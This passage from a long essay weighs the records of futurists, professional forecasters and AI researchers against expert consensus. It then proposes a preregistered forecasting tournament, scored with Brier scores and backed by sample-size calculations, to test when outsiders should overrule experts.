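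A prediction could receive a 4 merely for being oddly detailed, and Arb did not look for an expert who had said the opposite, so the 40 percent is not the share of disputes that these outsiders won against the experts of their day. The raters also knew how things had turned out. Gavin Leech of Arb noticed that he often smirked at a claim and then realised it had come true under another name. A rater who misses such a match underrates the writer. Familiarity with a technology can also make a rater underrate how hard it was to foresee. Arb at first gave a high difficulty rating to Clarke's 1964 prediction that people would contact friends anywhere on Earth without knowing where those friends were. It later cut the rating to 3, and Karnofsky disagreed.

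The grades for accuracy are also partly subjective. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model find and grade the predictions in one Asimov article, using Arb's scale. The model and Arb gave the same grade to 7 of the 10 predictions they both found. When the grades differed, the model's was generally harsher.

### Futurists graded as written

Dan Luu, a software engineer, took his sample from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. He marked a prediction right only if it came true as written, counted near misses as wrong, and did not grade statements that something "may" happen.

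Luu gave far lower scores than Arb did. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who expects technological progress to keep accelerating, got 7 percent. Michio Kaku, a physicist, got 3 percent on the part of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon got 10 percent. Others were too vague to score or had placed nearly all their predictions too far in the future.

Some of these futurists came close to pure first-principles analysis, applying a general principle without checking the details of the subject. In 1969, Jacque Fresco derived future society from the values he assumed people would hold, and Luu found that none of Fresco's predictions that had come due were right. Kaku argued that physicists are especially good at foreseeing the broad outlines of the future. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020 but fiber optics to survive, because he put great weight on technologies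 that use quantum effects. In 2001, Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was rising by almost half a year annually and would be rising by more than a year annually within a decade, but American life expectancy was rising by about 0.2 years annually.

Luu then looked for better forecasters and found them among insiders. Steve Yegge, a programmer who wrote in 2004 about where software was heading, scored 4.5 out of 9. The predictions in 1990s memos by Bill Gates and other Microsoft leaders were too vague about timing to score, but Luu thought they were uncannily accurate about the internet's future. He concluded that good forecasters know their subject deeply and study their own mistakes.

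This is weaker evidence than his scores for the futurists, because he picked the insiders from memory after finding that no one on the independent list did well. Lists of vindicated outsiders have the same flaw. He also gives a counterexample from Microsoft, where Steve Ballmer, with information as good as Gates's a decade earlier, said there was "no chance" that the iPhone would win significant market share.

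Luu's other good forecaster, Bryan Caplan, offers bets to people who have made extreme claims, and had won 23 out of 23. But he chose which claims to bet against, and he was lucky at least once. He had bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020, and Britain left a month after the deadline.

### One forecaster, several scores

Kurzweil's case shows how much of the disagreement between Luu and Karnofsky comes from method, since both discuss him. Kurzweil's business partner Peter Diamandis claimed that 86 percent of Kurzweil's predictions had come true. Luu graded the Wikipedia list that Diamandis cited and found 4 of 59 right, or 7 of 62 with some doubtful entries included.

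Karnofsky used volunteers' grades of the predictions Kurzweil made in 1999 about 2009 and 2019. For 2009, about as many were true or weakly true as were false or weakly false. For 2019, almost three times as many were false or weakly false as were true or weakly true. Karnofsky called the record somewhere between mediocre and fine.

Luu objected that Karnofsky had added up all the votes, even though volunteers had skipped whichever predictions they liked. Volunteers rated predictions from 1 (true) to 5 (false), and only 3 of the 105 predictions for 2019 had an average rating that rounded to "true". A reader who excluded volunteers who had skipped many predictions found that the results depend heavily on the rule used to calculate them.

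| Rule for calling a prediction true | Predictions that pass, out of 105 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Average rating below 1.5** | 3 | 3% |
| **Median rating is "true"** | 6 | 6% |
| **Average rating below 2** | 8 | 8% |
| **Most common rating is "true"** | 14 | 13% |

Volunteers disagreed widely over a prediction about cochlear implants because they interpreted "very effective" and "widely used" differently. "True" was the most common rating, but the average was about 2.5.

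Even the most generous rule in the table gives Kurzweil's predictions a poor score, so Luu is right that people should not trust them as written. Strict grading, though, treats a forecast for 2010 that comes true in 2011 the same as one that never comes true. Refusing to grade "may" statements is fair, since nothing could refute them, but it limits grading to a writer's most confident claims.

Luu also thinks Arb was too lenient. Arb marked as right a passage in which Asimov only asks whether computers would make sport too predictable, which Luu would not have counted as a prediction. Even if every ambiguous case counted as a miss, though, the three novelists would score 28 to 40 percent, well above any futurist Luu could score. Different standards for "right" probably explain some of the remaining gap, and the novelists may also have been better at predicting.

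Older forecasts by professional futurists fit Karnofsky's view that interesting long-range predictions come true 40 to 50 percent of the time. In 1967, the military strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published forecasts of technology for the year 2000. Kahn's institute employed at least 80 staff, according to Open Philanthropy. A 2002 assessment judged about 45 percent of the forecasts accurate, which is close to Clarke's record. One of Karnofsky's colleagues thought Kahn and Wiener had meant to be 90 to 95 percent sure, which would make them badly overconfident.

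### Ten years of professional outlooks

Outsiders with poor scores may still match the professionals, so the professionals need grading too. Every December, banks and risk consultancies publish outlooks for the coming year. In *Scoring a decade of Wall Street and political-risk forecasts*, Mouynes (2026) used published criteria to grade 135 of them from fifteen institutions, including Goldman Sachs, Citi and the International Monetary Fund. A second researcher scored every outlook independently.

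Only about 22 of the 135 (16 percent) named the event that later moved markets, and three described how it would affect an investor's holdings. Most outlooks gave no probabilities or deadlines, and many of their warnings were themes too broad for any outcome to contradict, such as that AI is a risk. The banks expected American share prices to rise in 2022, when prices fell 19 percent, and set their targets too low for 2023, when prices rose 24 percent.

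The 16 percent can't be compared directly with the futurists' scores, because naming in advance the one event that will matter most is much harder than getting an average prediction right. Mouynes also runs a geopolitical advisory firm that competes with some of the institutions she graded. Her result shows that professional outlooks seldom identify the coming shock, but she did not test any outsiders on the same task, so it does not show whether anyone else does better.

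Mouynes discusses one outsider, the lecturer Jiang Xueqin, who became famous online for predicting the war between the United States and Iran and the closing of the Strait of Hormuz. She says he has made hundreds of predictions, most of them wrong or still undecided. She then praises a statistical model that predicted all four semi-finalists of the 2026 football World Cup. That is also a single success, but the model publishes odds for many matches, so anyone can check the rest of its record.

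### When human-level AI would arrive

People have been predicting the arrival of human-level artificial intelligence since the 1950s. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI*, collected 95 such forecasts, 62 by experts and 33 by non-experts, and reduced each to a single date. They reported that the two groups' forecasts were indistinguishable. In each group, a little over a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away (21 of the 62 and 13 of the 33). Fifteen older forecasts that had already failed showed the same pattern.

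The comparison rests on a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* points out that the published spreadsheet has a column for how forecasters reached their predictions, but none for whether they were experts. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have taken the label "expert authority" in that column to mean "expert". Exactly 62 forecasts carry the label. An AI researcher who gave a model or an argument was therefore counted as a non-expert, and a journalist who quoted researchers was counted as an expert. Kurzweil and four others appear in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledge the error.

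Armstrong then regrouped the forecasts by the kind of person who had made them.

| Forecasters | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| **Researchers working towards human-level AI** | 54% | 8% |
| **Other AI researchers** | 27% | 23% |
| **Futurists** | 47% | 20% |
| **Everyone else** | 13% | 50% |

The groups look different, though each is small. The difference doesn't show which group was more accurate. The original finding wouldn't have shown that either, since two groups can give the same spread of dates when one copies the other.

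Published forecasts are also a biased sample of a field's opinion. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that optimists are more likely to become AI researchers, and that people are more likely to publish early dates than late ones. An old poll suggests how large this bias can be. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* describes a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. Most apparently expected human-level AI to arrive after 2014, and they were right, while well-known individuals had promised it much sooner. Armstrong and Sotala's list counts the whole poll as one forecast. As with global cooling, the most quoted statements of the 1970s did not represent the field.

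### Researchers' dates for AI milestones

Modern surveys cover narrower achievements, some of which AI systems have since reached. In 2016, several hundred AI researchers estimated when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do each of 32 tasks. The table compares some of their median estimates with what happened.

| Milestone | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **Beat the best humans at the video game *Angry Birds*** | 2020 | No program had done it by early 2020. |
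| **Beat professional testers at all Atari games** | 2026 | A DeepMind program passed a human benchmark on 57 games in 2020. |
| **Write a high-school essay that would get high grades** | 2026 | Chatbots could do this by early 2023. |
| **Routinely prove theorems fit for top journals** | about 2060 | AI systems settled several famous open problems in 2026. |

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, gave the researchers' median forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. That is only modestly better than always saying 50 percent, which scores 0.25. By his count, the researchers had expected 9 milestones by then, and 10 had happened. Their timing was about right overall, as the forecasts would have scored 0.26 with every milestone placed 1.5 times further away and 0.29 with every milestone 1.5 times closer. Levermore had to decide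 for himself whether some milestones had happened, and changing his mind about two of them moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21.

He wrote that early in 2023, when only the nearer milestones could be scored. The mathematics forecast now looks about three decades too late, and the ambiguity of "routinely" can explain only part of that gap. Researchers seem to have predicted the next few years fairly well but later developments poorly.

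Their later answers have been unstable as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, compares two surveys taken a year apart. The median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047, while the date for full automation of labour, which sounds similar, moved from 2164 to 2116. Sarma and colleagues also found that changing the wording within one definition can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years. Because the medians depend this much on the question, they are a poor measure of what the field believes.

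Kurzweil's 7 percent is a poor reason to dismiss all his forecasts, because a forecaster can be unreliable on average and still be closer than the field on one important question. In 1999 he predicted that a computer would pass for human in conversation by 2029. That is a lower bar than beating people at every task, but his general expectation of AI within decades is holding up better than the dates most researchers gave in 2016.

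### Yudkowsky's record and the Olympiad

Eliezer Yudkowsky has the most debated record on AI of any first-principles thinker. He argued against epistemic modesty in *Inadequate Equilibria*. He has no university degree, but he has worked on AI for over two decades and is hardly an outsider now. By 2022 he was writing that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity.

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, argued that year that others in the field were deferring to Yudkowsky too much. Yudkowsky's early arguments had persuaded many people to take the danger seriously, but Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky's technological forecasts were biased towards drama and overconfidence. As a young man, for example, Yudkowsky had expected nanotechnology (molecular-scale engineering) to kill everyone, probably within about a decade. In the 2000s he was very confident of a *fast take-off*, in which an AI quickly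 goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, although the case for it had large gaps.

Critics complained that Garfinkel had hand-picked his examples, which he had acknowledged himself. He later explained that he had read old papers and mailing lists, formed a bad impression, and written down the cases that came to mind first. He conceded that he should have described this process and that he had not supported his main thesis well enough. He also considered dropping one example he had doubts about. But he did not accept that anyone's youthful writing would look as bad, because few people come to believe that a technology will soon kill everyone and build a career on that belief.

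Another AI safety researcher objected to counting errors. He argued that it favours people who say little, because only people who make big claims can have a mixed record. He said it also favours people who publish what they believe after deferring to others over those who publish their own reading of the evidence, which invites the sort of information cascade that worried Habryka. On this view, people should listen to Yudkowsky because he finds ideas worth examining, and his exact probabilities matter less. Garfinkel replied that the field already took the risk seriously and now needed to know whether the chance of disaster was 5 percent or 99 percent.

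They were partly answering different questions, one about ideas and the other about verdicts. On the narrower question of accuracy, Garfinkel's list is selected for failures, just as lists of vindicated outsiders are selected for successes. It shows that Yudkowsky made some serious errors, but it can't give a failure rate. To get one, someone would have to collect all his predictions, as Arb did for Clarke, and have them graded by people who don't know who made them.

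Yudkowsky has since had a success with a numerical forecast. In late 2021 he and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who expected more gradual progress, discussed whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students, by 2025. Christiano recorded their probabilities in a public post in February 2022, with his own under 8 percent and Yudkowsky's over 16 percent. AI systems reached the standard in July 2025. Participants in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament had answered a similar question in 2022.

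| Forecaster | Probability of a gold-level result | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| **Yudkowsky** | 16% | 0.71 |
| **AI experts in the tournament** | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| **Christiano** | 8% | 0.85 |
| **Superforecasters in the tournament** | 2.3% | 0.95 |

Yudkowsky was closest, but he too thought the result unlikely. He gave the gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did and about seven times the probability that the superforecasters did. An observer who had thought Yudkowsky and Christiano equally likely to be the better judge of such questions should now put the chance that it is Yudkowsky at two in three.

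Misses on similar questions would quickly cancel the evidence the Olympiad result gives for Yudkowsky. Each time he gave 16 percent and Christiano gave 8 percent to an event that did not happen, the odds favouring Yudkowsky would fall by about 9 percent, so eight such misses would cancel the one hit. Even if events of this kind happen 16 percent of the time, it would take nearly ninety independent questions, on average, to favour Yudkowsky by twenty to one. A fair score of his record has to count both his misses and his hits, including the Olympiad result.

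The result also bears on only one of his beliefs. It counts somewhat against the gradual progress Christiano expected, but it adds little to the case that AI will destroy humanity, since AI could win a gold medal either way.

A correct prediction is better evidence for a forecaster's method when he has written down the steps that lead to it and those come true as well. Luu gives the example of Dixon, who correctly predicted that software would always have bugs, but for the wrong reason. Dixon thought programmers would be too busy rewriting software for each new generation of computers, which causes few of the bugs that people meet. Yegge's correct predictions impressed Luu more because they often came true for the reasons Yegge had given. Yudkowsky offered his 16 percent as a minimum and said he would have to look into the question before giving a firmer figure. Because he had not derived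 it step by step, its success is evidence for his general expectation that AI would advance in surprising jumps, but very little evidence that first-principles analysis produces accurate forecasts.

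## A test on new questions

In most of the records so far, the people who made the claims chose their own subjects, and the people who graded the claims already knew what had happened. A test on questions that nobody can answer yet avoids both problems if the organisers fix every rule in advance. It could estimate *w*, the share of disputes that outsiders win, and show how far to trust each side's stated confidence.

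### Drawing the questions

The organisers begin with a pool of claims that some study or event will settle by a set date. Some can come from work already under way, such as registered trials of current treatments, planned repeats of published experiments, and measurements that a laboratory is due to report. These claims cost little to include, but researchers mostly test beliefs that somebody already doubts, as the medical reviews showed. To cover beliefs that nobody doubts, the organisers would have to draw accepted claims at random from current textbooks and guidelines and pay for new tests of them. The two groups need separate scores, because experts will probably fail more often on the first.

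The organisers close the list of questions before anyone answers, then draw from it at random. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses this method to compare AI systems with human forecasters. It keeps a bank of several thousand questions, draws 1,000 every two weeks, and uses 200 of those when it surveys people. A random draw helps only if the bank contains suitable questions. According to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), the ForecastBench questions include the ratings of chess players, and a similar series on Metaculus asks about podcast rankings. No field has a consensus on podcast rankings, so such questions would not help here.

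Drawing the questions by lottery matters because people who write questions tend to pick surprising ones. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) pooled studies in which people answered two-choice questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, and said how sure they were. In some studies, the researchers had drawn items at random from a defined class, such as all the world's countries. In the others, they had picked the questions some other way or had not said how.

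| How researchers chose the questions | Sets of results | Average confidence | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Picked** | 95 | 73% | 64% |
| **Drawn at random** | 35 | 73% | 72% |

People were equally confident on picked and random questions, but they looked badly overconfident only on the picked ones. This was partly because the picked questions were harder. When Juslin and colleagues compared sets of equal difficulty, people were still overconfident by 10 points on picked questions and 5 on random ones. The participants were ordinary people answering general knowledge questions, so the size of the effect may differ for experts. But an organiser who collects famous controversies could make any field look overconfident, which was Caplan's complaint about Tetlock's questions.

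A larger sample does not fix this. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) sampled conversations that users had graded for satisfaction, slightly favoring answers the users had rejected. The correlation between an answer's grade and its chance of selection was only about 0.03. The resulting error persisted as the sample grew, and the 95 percent confidence intervals contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time.

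The organisers may still select questions from the pool by anything the participants are told with the question, such as the field or the deadline. Selecting by the answer biases the results, as *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026), a test of forecasts about simulated worlds, points out. Suppose experts give a 90 percent probability to each of 100 claims, and 90 hold. If an editor keeps all 10 claims that failed but only 10 that held, because the failures are more interesting, the experts seem to be right only half the time, although they were perfectly calibrated.

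A test that ends after three years cannot detect an error that lasts for fifty, such as the rejection of continental drift. Later deadlines help, and ForecastBench includes some that are ten years away, but a forward-looking test will always be better at measuring mistakes that are corrected quickly.

### Measuring the consensus

The organisers also need to know what the experts think, ideally from a survey of many of them. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, showed that such a survey can be quick. In June 2023 they invited 20,085 scientists at 30 institutions in 12 countries to respond to one statement, that science has put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes Covid-19. Nearly all received a very short email from someone at their own institution, with a link to a five-point scale. About a third (6,807)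 answered.

To test expert failure, this survey would need to ask for a probability as well as agreement on a five-point scale, because agreement cannot be scored against an outcome. It should also ask respondents for their speciality. Vickers and colleagues included anyone with a relevant doctorate and a university post in one of five broad fields, from physics to the health sciences, because a small group of specialists can become an echo chamber. That is reasonable for their purpose, but here it would mix errors by virologists with errors by physicists. The organisers can survey both groups and score them separately.

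Low response rates are another problem. If a third of those invited reply and 90 percent of them accept a claim, the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 31 to 97 percent. The true share is probably far from both extremes, but the organisers can check by picking some of the non-repliers at random and following up with them until most answer.

They then apply a threshold that they set beforehand. For example, a claim might count as consensus if at least 80 percent of the specialists put its probability on the same side of 50 percent. They exclude questions that divide the specialists from the main comparison, because there is no consensus for an outsider to contradict. Each specialist should give their own reading of the evidence before seeing the others' answers.

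### Choosing the outsiders

A commenter at Slate Star Codex describes how a swindler can appear to have a perfect record of predictions. He phones 1,000 people, tells half that a share price will rise and half that it will fall, and calls back only those who heard the right prediction. After eight rounds, about four people believe he is never wrong. The same thing happens by accident if 1,000 outsiders each guess the answers to eight yes-no questions and someone writes about the four or so who got them all right. So the organisers have to choose the outsiders before the outcomes are known, by a rule that anyone could apply.

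One possible rule includes everyone who has no degree, post or research record in the field and who, before a set date, published a signed argument that a named majority view in it is wrong. The organisers find these people with a fixed set of search terms, invite all of them or a random sample, and report how many refuse, because people who suspect they would do badly have a reason to stay away. Superforecasters could also take part, but their scores must stay separate, since most of them have not rejected any consensus.

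The organisers can then split the contrarians at random into two groups:

- People in one group work out their answers from mechanisms and evidence without seeing the survey of experts. Their scores show how good first-principles analysis is.
- People in the other group see the survey first and decide when to depart from it. Their scores show whether outsiders can tell when to overrule experts, which Lewis thought they could not do reliably.

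A third group, recruited in the same way, serves as a control. The organisers tell its members only the base rate, for example that 80 percent of similar claims held up in earlier tests, and do not let them research the question. If the base rate is unknown, they can estimate it from a first batch of questions. An outsider who does no better than the control group may have gained only from knowing that experts are sometimes wrong.

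Always answering 50 percent is too weak a standard for this purpose. About 30 percent of the yes-no questions on Metaculus resolve "yes", so someone who answers 30 percent to every one gets a Brier score of about 0.21 without knowing anything about any of them. Always answering 50 percent gets 0.25, and lower is better.

### Recording the answers and settling them

Each participant gives a probability and a short written reason, and the organisers lock both before any outcome is known. Raters who don't know who wrote each reason then mark whether it rests on a mechanism, past frequencies or somebody's authority, since an outsider who quotes a specialist blog has not reasoned from first principles. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) combined 60 scores for each explanation into a single quality measure and compared it with the forecasts' accuracy. It also published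 its accuracy measures in advance, including the gap between each person's Brier score and that of the crowd's median forecast, which would suit a comparison with a consensus.

Prizes can lead people to give forecasts that differ from their real estimates. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, describes the football forecasting tournaments of the mathematics department at the University of York. In 2010 he was leading with a few matches to go, so he made his remaining forecasts more cautious than his real estimates to protect his position. People who are behind may instead give extreme forecasts in the hope of a lucky win. Contrarians could be especially tempted to do this, since a single bold success can make them famous. To prevent these distortions, the organisers should collect all the answers at the start and pay people in proportion to their average score instead of rewarding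 the top few.

For every question, the rules name the person or data source that will settle it, the date, and a substitute in case the source disappears. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) measured how often questions are cancelled or settled wrongly in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*. Their AI agents wrote 1,499 questions about world events and later settled them, and a human forecaster checked a random 100. Three had to be cancelled because data were missing, in one case because a US government shutdown had stopped their collection. The agents had settled two questions wrongly and failed to cancel two others, so Bosse and colleagues put the agents' error rate at about 5 percent. They estimated a cancellation rate of about 4 percent, compared with about 8 percent on Metaculus, where people write the questions.

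Errors like these matter most when few claims fail. If the settler reversed 2 percent of the answers, 300 true claims would produce about six apparent failures of expert consensus. A person should therefore check at least every apparent failure, without knowing which side predicted it. The human checker took 13 minutes per question on average, so checking all 300 would take about 65 hours.

Some outsiders will leave questions blank. Karger and colleagues fill a blank with the crowd's forecast for questions from prediction markets and with 50 percent for the others, and they acknowledge that some people may find the first rule too generous. If blanks were filled with the expert consensus, an outsider could tie the experts on any question by skipping it. The base rate is a fairer substitute, since someone who knew nothing else would forecast it.

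### Comparisons to keep apart

Both sides have to answer the same questions, because a Brier score depends on how unpredictable the events are. MacKay concludes that there is no fair way to compare scores from tournaments about different events. Even with identical questions, four choices can change which side wins.

Scoring all the questions, rather than only the contested ones, mostly rewards agreement with the experts and can hide who is wrong in the disputes. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (Guo, Li and Mu, 2026) gives an example with two weather forecasters.

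| Days | First forecaster's chance of rain | Second forecaster's chance of rain | Days with rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 to 30** | 1/3 | 2/3 | 20 |
| **31 to 60** | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| **61 to 90** | 2/3 | 1/3 | 20 |

Each forecaster is perfectly calibrated. The first gives a one-third chance of rain on 60 days and a two-thirds chance on 30, and it rains on 20 days in each group. The same is true of the second. Yet on the 60 days when they disagree, it rains two days in three, so whoever gives the lower figure, one-third, gives half the actual rate. An outsider and a field could likewise both be well calibrated in general and badly calibrated on the questions where they disagree.

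The test therefore needs a separate score for contested questions, which the organisers could define as those where the outsider and the consensus fall on opposite sides of 50 percent. In a small survey, some questions will look contested only because the survey happened to reach unusually confident experts. To avoid this, the organisers can use the answers from a random half of the experts to decide which questions are contested, and score the answers from the other half.

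**Assigned and chosen questions.** Each outsider first answers questions that the organisers assign at random, then chooses others from the list. The assigned questions show how well he does against the field in general, and the chosen ones show whether he can find its weak points. *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2017) found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions than bad ones, so people's choices are evidence of their skill.

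Free choice also lets people improve their scores by choosing easy questions. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) corrects for this by comparing each person's score with the average score on the same question. Comparing the outsider with the consensus on each question makes the same correction. If outsiders won 10 percent of the disputes they were assigned and 25 percent of those they picked, they would have some ability to find errors, but the experts would still win most disputes in both groups.

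**One outsider or a pool.** Averaging forecasts improves the score even if nobody learns anything, as it did for Oliver with the oak tree. The gain always equals the variance of the forecasts. If a group's probabilities typically lie 20 points from its average, as Adam's and Beatrice's did, the variance is 0.2², or 0.04, so a random member will on average score 0.04 worse than the group's average forecast. One outsider compared with a hundred pooled experts therefore has a large handicap that is unrelated to knowledge.

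Still, this comparison is the one that matters to a reader deciding whether to believe a single critic, and it is hard to make precisely. In simulations from *Wisdom of the crowds forecasting the 2018 FIFA Men's World Cup* (2020), the winner of a contest to forecast the tournament's 64 matches would have needed about 576 matches to have a 95 percent chance of coming first, even if the winner's probabilities had been exactly right. Few people would answer that many questions with care, so the test can judge groups of outsiders much better than individuals.

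The organisers combine the answers of ten outsiders, combine those of ten experts by the same rule, and compare the results. With the variance above, a random pool of ten scores only 0.004 worse than the whole group, so the remaining gap between the pools reflects what the groups know. The organisers can draw many sets of ten from each side and average the results, so that one lucky draw doesn't decide the comparison. The tournament against the intelligence analysts showed that the choice of rule also matters.

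### Ninety percent against thirty

Suppose the experts give a 90 percent chance to every claim in a set of contested questions, the outsiders give 30 percent, and a share *h* of the claims hold. When a claim holds, the experts' Brier score is 0.01 and the outsiders' is 0.49. When it fails, the scores are 0.81 and 0.09. On average, therefore:

- The experts score 0.81 − 0.8*h*.
- The outsiders score 0.09 + 0.4*h*.

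The two are equal at *h* = 0.6, halfway between 30 and 90 percent, and the outsiders do better only if fewer than 60 percent of the claims hold.

If 80 percent hold, the experts score 0.17 and the outsiders 0.41. The experts had implied that 10 percent of their claims would fail, and 20 percent did, but the experts still scored much better than the outsiders. A journalist could truthfully report that the consensus failed twice as often as the experts had implied, and a reader might wrongly conclude that its critics were right.

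Outsiders can also win this contest without being right in most disputes. If 55 percent of the claims hold, the outsiders score 0.31 and the experts 0.37, even though the experts were right more often. The outsiders win because their forecasts were 25 points too low, while the experts' were 35 points too high. The organisers should report both the Brier score and *w*, and say beforehand which one decides the contest. The Brier score is more useful to someone who has to place bets or weigh risks, and *w* to someone who only wants to know which side to believe.

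### Splitting the score

A Brier score does not show why someone did badly. MacKay explains a standard way to split it into three parts. First, group a person's answers by the probability given. Let *N* be the number of questions, and *f* the share of all the claims that held. In group *k* there are *N*ₖ questions, the person gave the probability *q*ₖ, and a share *f*ₖ held. Then

Brier score = *f*(1 − *f*) − (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *f*)² + (1/*N*) Σ *N*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *f*ₖ)²

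The first term, *uncertainty*, depends only on the claims, so it is the same for everybody. The second, *resolution*, measures how well a person separates claims that hold from claims that fail, and higher resolution lowers the score. The third, *calibration* error, raises the score.

In the example where 80 percent of the claims hold, the uncertainty is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The table adds a control group that always gives the base rate and a hypothetical selective critic. The critic accepts the experts' 90 percent for 80 of 100 claims and gives 40 percent to the other 20. Of the 80 claims he accepts, 72 hold, and of the 20 he doubts, 8 hold.

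| Who answered | Uncertainty | Resolution | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts**, 90% for every claim | 0.16 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| **Outsiders**, 30% for every claim | 0.16 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| **Control group**, 80% for every claim | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 |
| **Selective critic**, 90% or 40% | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.12 |

The experts and the outsiders both have zero resolution, because each gave every claim the same probability. The outsiders lose entirely because of poor calibration. The control group knows nothing about the claims but narrowly beats the experts, which shows that overconfidence slightly worsened the experts' score. Only the selective critic shows insight, because he can tell which of the field's beliefs are weak.

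His advantage comes from the 20 claims he doubts. On those he scores 0.24 and the experts 0.49, while on the other 80 they tie. By the rule for contested questions, he wins 12 of his 20 disputes. To find people like him, the organisers should look at resolution as well as the total score, because a critic who doubts every claim equally may beat an overconfident field without helping anyone find its mistakes.

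### How many questions it takes

The worse forecaster can easily win a small contest. MacKay calculates that over 100 questions with roughly even odds, a forecaster whose probabilities are all ten points off has about a 16 percent chance of beating one who knows the true probabilities. The organisers therefore have to work out in advance how many questions they need. The usual standard is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference (80 percent *power*) and a 5 percent risk of reporting one when none exists.

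In the example, a claim that holds puts the experts ahead by 0.48, and a claim that fails puts the outsiders ahead by 0.72. The experts' average lead is therefore 1.2(*h* − 0.6), and its variance for a single question is 1.44*h*(1 − *h*). The number of questions needed is about

*n* = 7.85 × *h*(1 − *h*)/(*h* − 0.6)²

where 7.85 comes from the chosen levels of power and risk.

| Claims that hold | Experts' score | Outsiders' score | Independent questions needed |
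|---|---|---|---|
| **80%** | 0.17 | 0.41 | about 32 |
| **65%** | 0.29 | 0.35 | about 710 |
| **60%** | 0.33 | 0.33 | no number is enough |
| **55%** | 0.37 | 0.31 | about 780 |
| **40%** | 0.49 | 0.25 | about 48 |

Detecting a clear win takes only a few dozen questions on which the two sides disagree, and detecting a narrow one takes hundreds. If they disagree on a tenth of the pool, the organisers need to draw about 320 questions to get 32 disagreements and about 7,100 to get 710, plus some extra to allow for cancellations.

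The questions must also be independent. Ten questions about the same epidemic may all depend on one unexpected variant, so they count as far fewer than ten tests. The formula for experts with correlated errors applies here too. If the gaps between the two sides' scores within each group of ten questions have a correlation of 0.3, each group counts as about 2.7 independent questions, and the number of questions needed rises from 32 to about 120, or from 710 to about 2,600. ForecastBench asks about one quantity at several dates, so it has fewer independent scores than its total suggests.

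To show that a consensus fails less than 1 percent of the time, the organisers need about 300 independent claims with no failures. Vickers would need the same for his rule. If the true failure rate were 1 percent, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of seeing no failures in 300 claims. If one claim fails, they need about 470 claims, and if two fail, about 630.

The test should include enough questions to assess each field separately. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades on the prediction markets Kalshi and Polymarket, and found that the same price implied different probabilities in different subjects. A political contract on Kalshi at 70 cents a week before the result implied a chance of roughly 83 percent, while short-term weather prices were too extreme. An average over all subjects would hide these opposite errors. Le also found that about half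 of the apparent variation in calibration was noise, after accounting for the many contracts that concern the same event. An organiser who reports results for ten fields from one modest contest would probably find false differences between them.

Results will arrive over months or years, and the organisers will want to look at them as they come in. If they check after every outcome and stop as soon as one side is significantly ahead, they will declare false winners far more than 5 percent of the time. They can either wait until the planned number of questions has been settled or use the method in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (Choe and Ramdas, 2021), which gives a range for the difference between two forecasters' scores that remains valid however often they check it.

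### Results that would vindicate each side

The results would support deference if the consensus beat an equal-sized pool of outsiders on contested questions, including those the outsiders had picked, by more than chance could explain. Outsiders who saw the survey should also do worse where they departed from it than they would have done by copying it. Lewis's strong form of modesty requires this result for every group of contrarians named in advance, so one clear and repeatable exception would count against it.

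The test would vindicate independent judgment if a group chosen beforehand won more than half of the disputes it picked, had a better Brier score than the consensus on them, and beat the control group, then did all three again on a second batch of questions. The repeat is needed because if the organisers test twenty groups at the 5 percent level, on average one will pass by luck. A second batch in a different field would also test whether the ability carries over. Slate Star Codex suggested asking people who forecast world affairs well about sports, industry trends, the global temperature in 2030 and what the next space probe will find.

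Several other outcomes are just as plausible, and each would support a narrower conclusion.

| Result on contested questions | Conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| **The experts beat the outsiders, but the control group beats the experts.** | People should believe the field's answers with less confidence than the field does. |
| **The outsiders beat the experts but not the control group.** | The experts were overconfident, and the outsiders could not tell which of their claims were weak. |
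| **The outsiders lose on assigned questions and win on picked ones.** | Outsiders can be worth believing on the points they choose to dispute, but not in general. |
| **Outsiders who saw the survey beat it, and those who worked alone lost to it.** | First-principles analysis works as a check on expert opinion, but not as a substitute for it. |
| **The range for the difference includes zero.** | The test was too small, or the two sides are about equally good. |

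In the last case, the width of the range matters. A range from −0.01 to +0.01 would show that the two sides are nearly equal, which would be remarkable for untrained people. A range from −0.2 to +0.2 would show almost nothing, and the organisers would need more questions before either side could claim support from the test.

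## A test on past disputes

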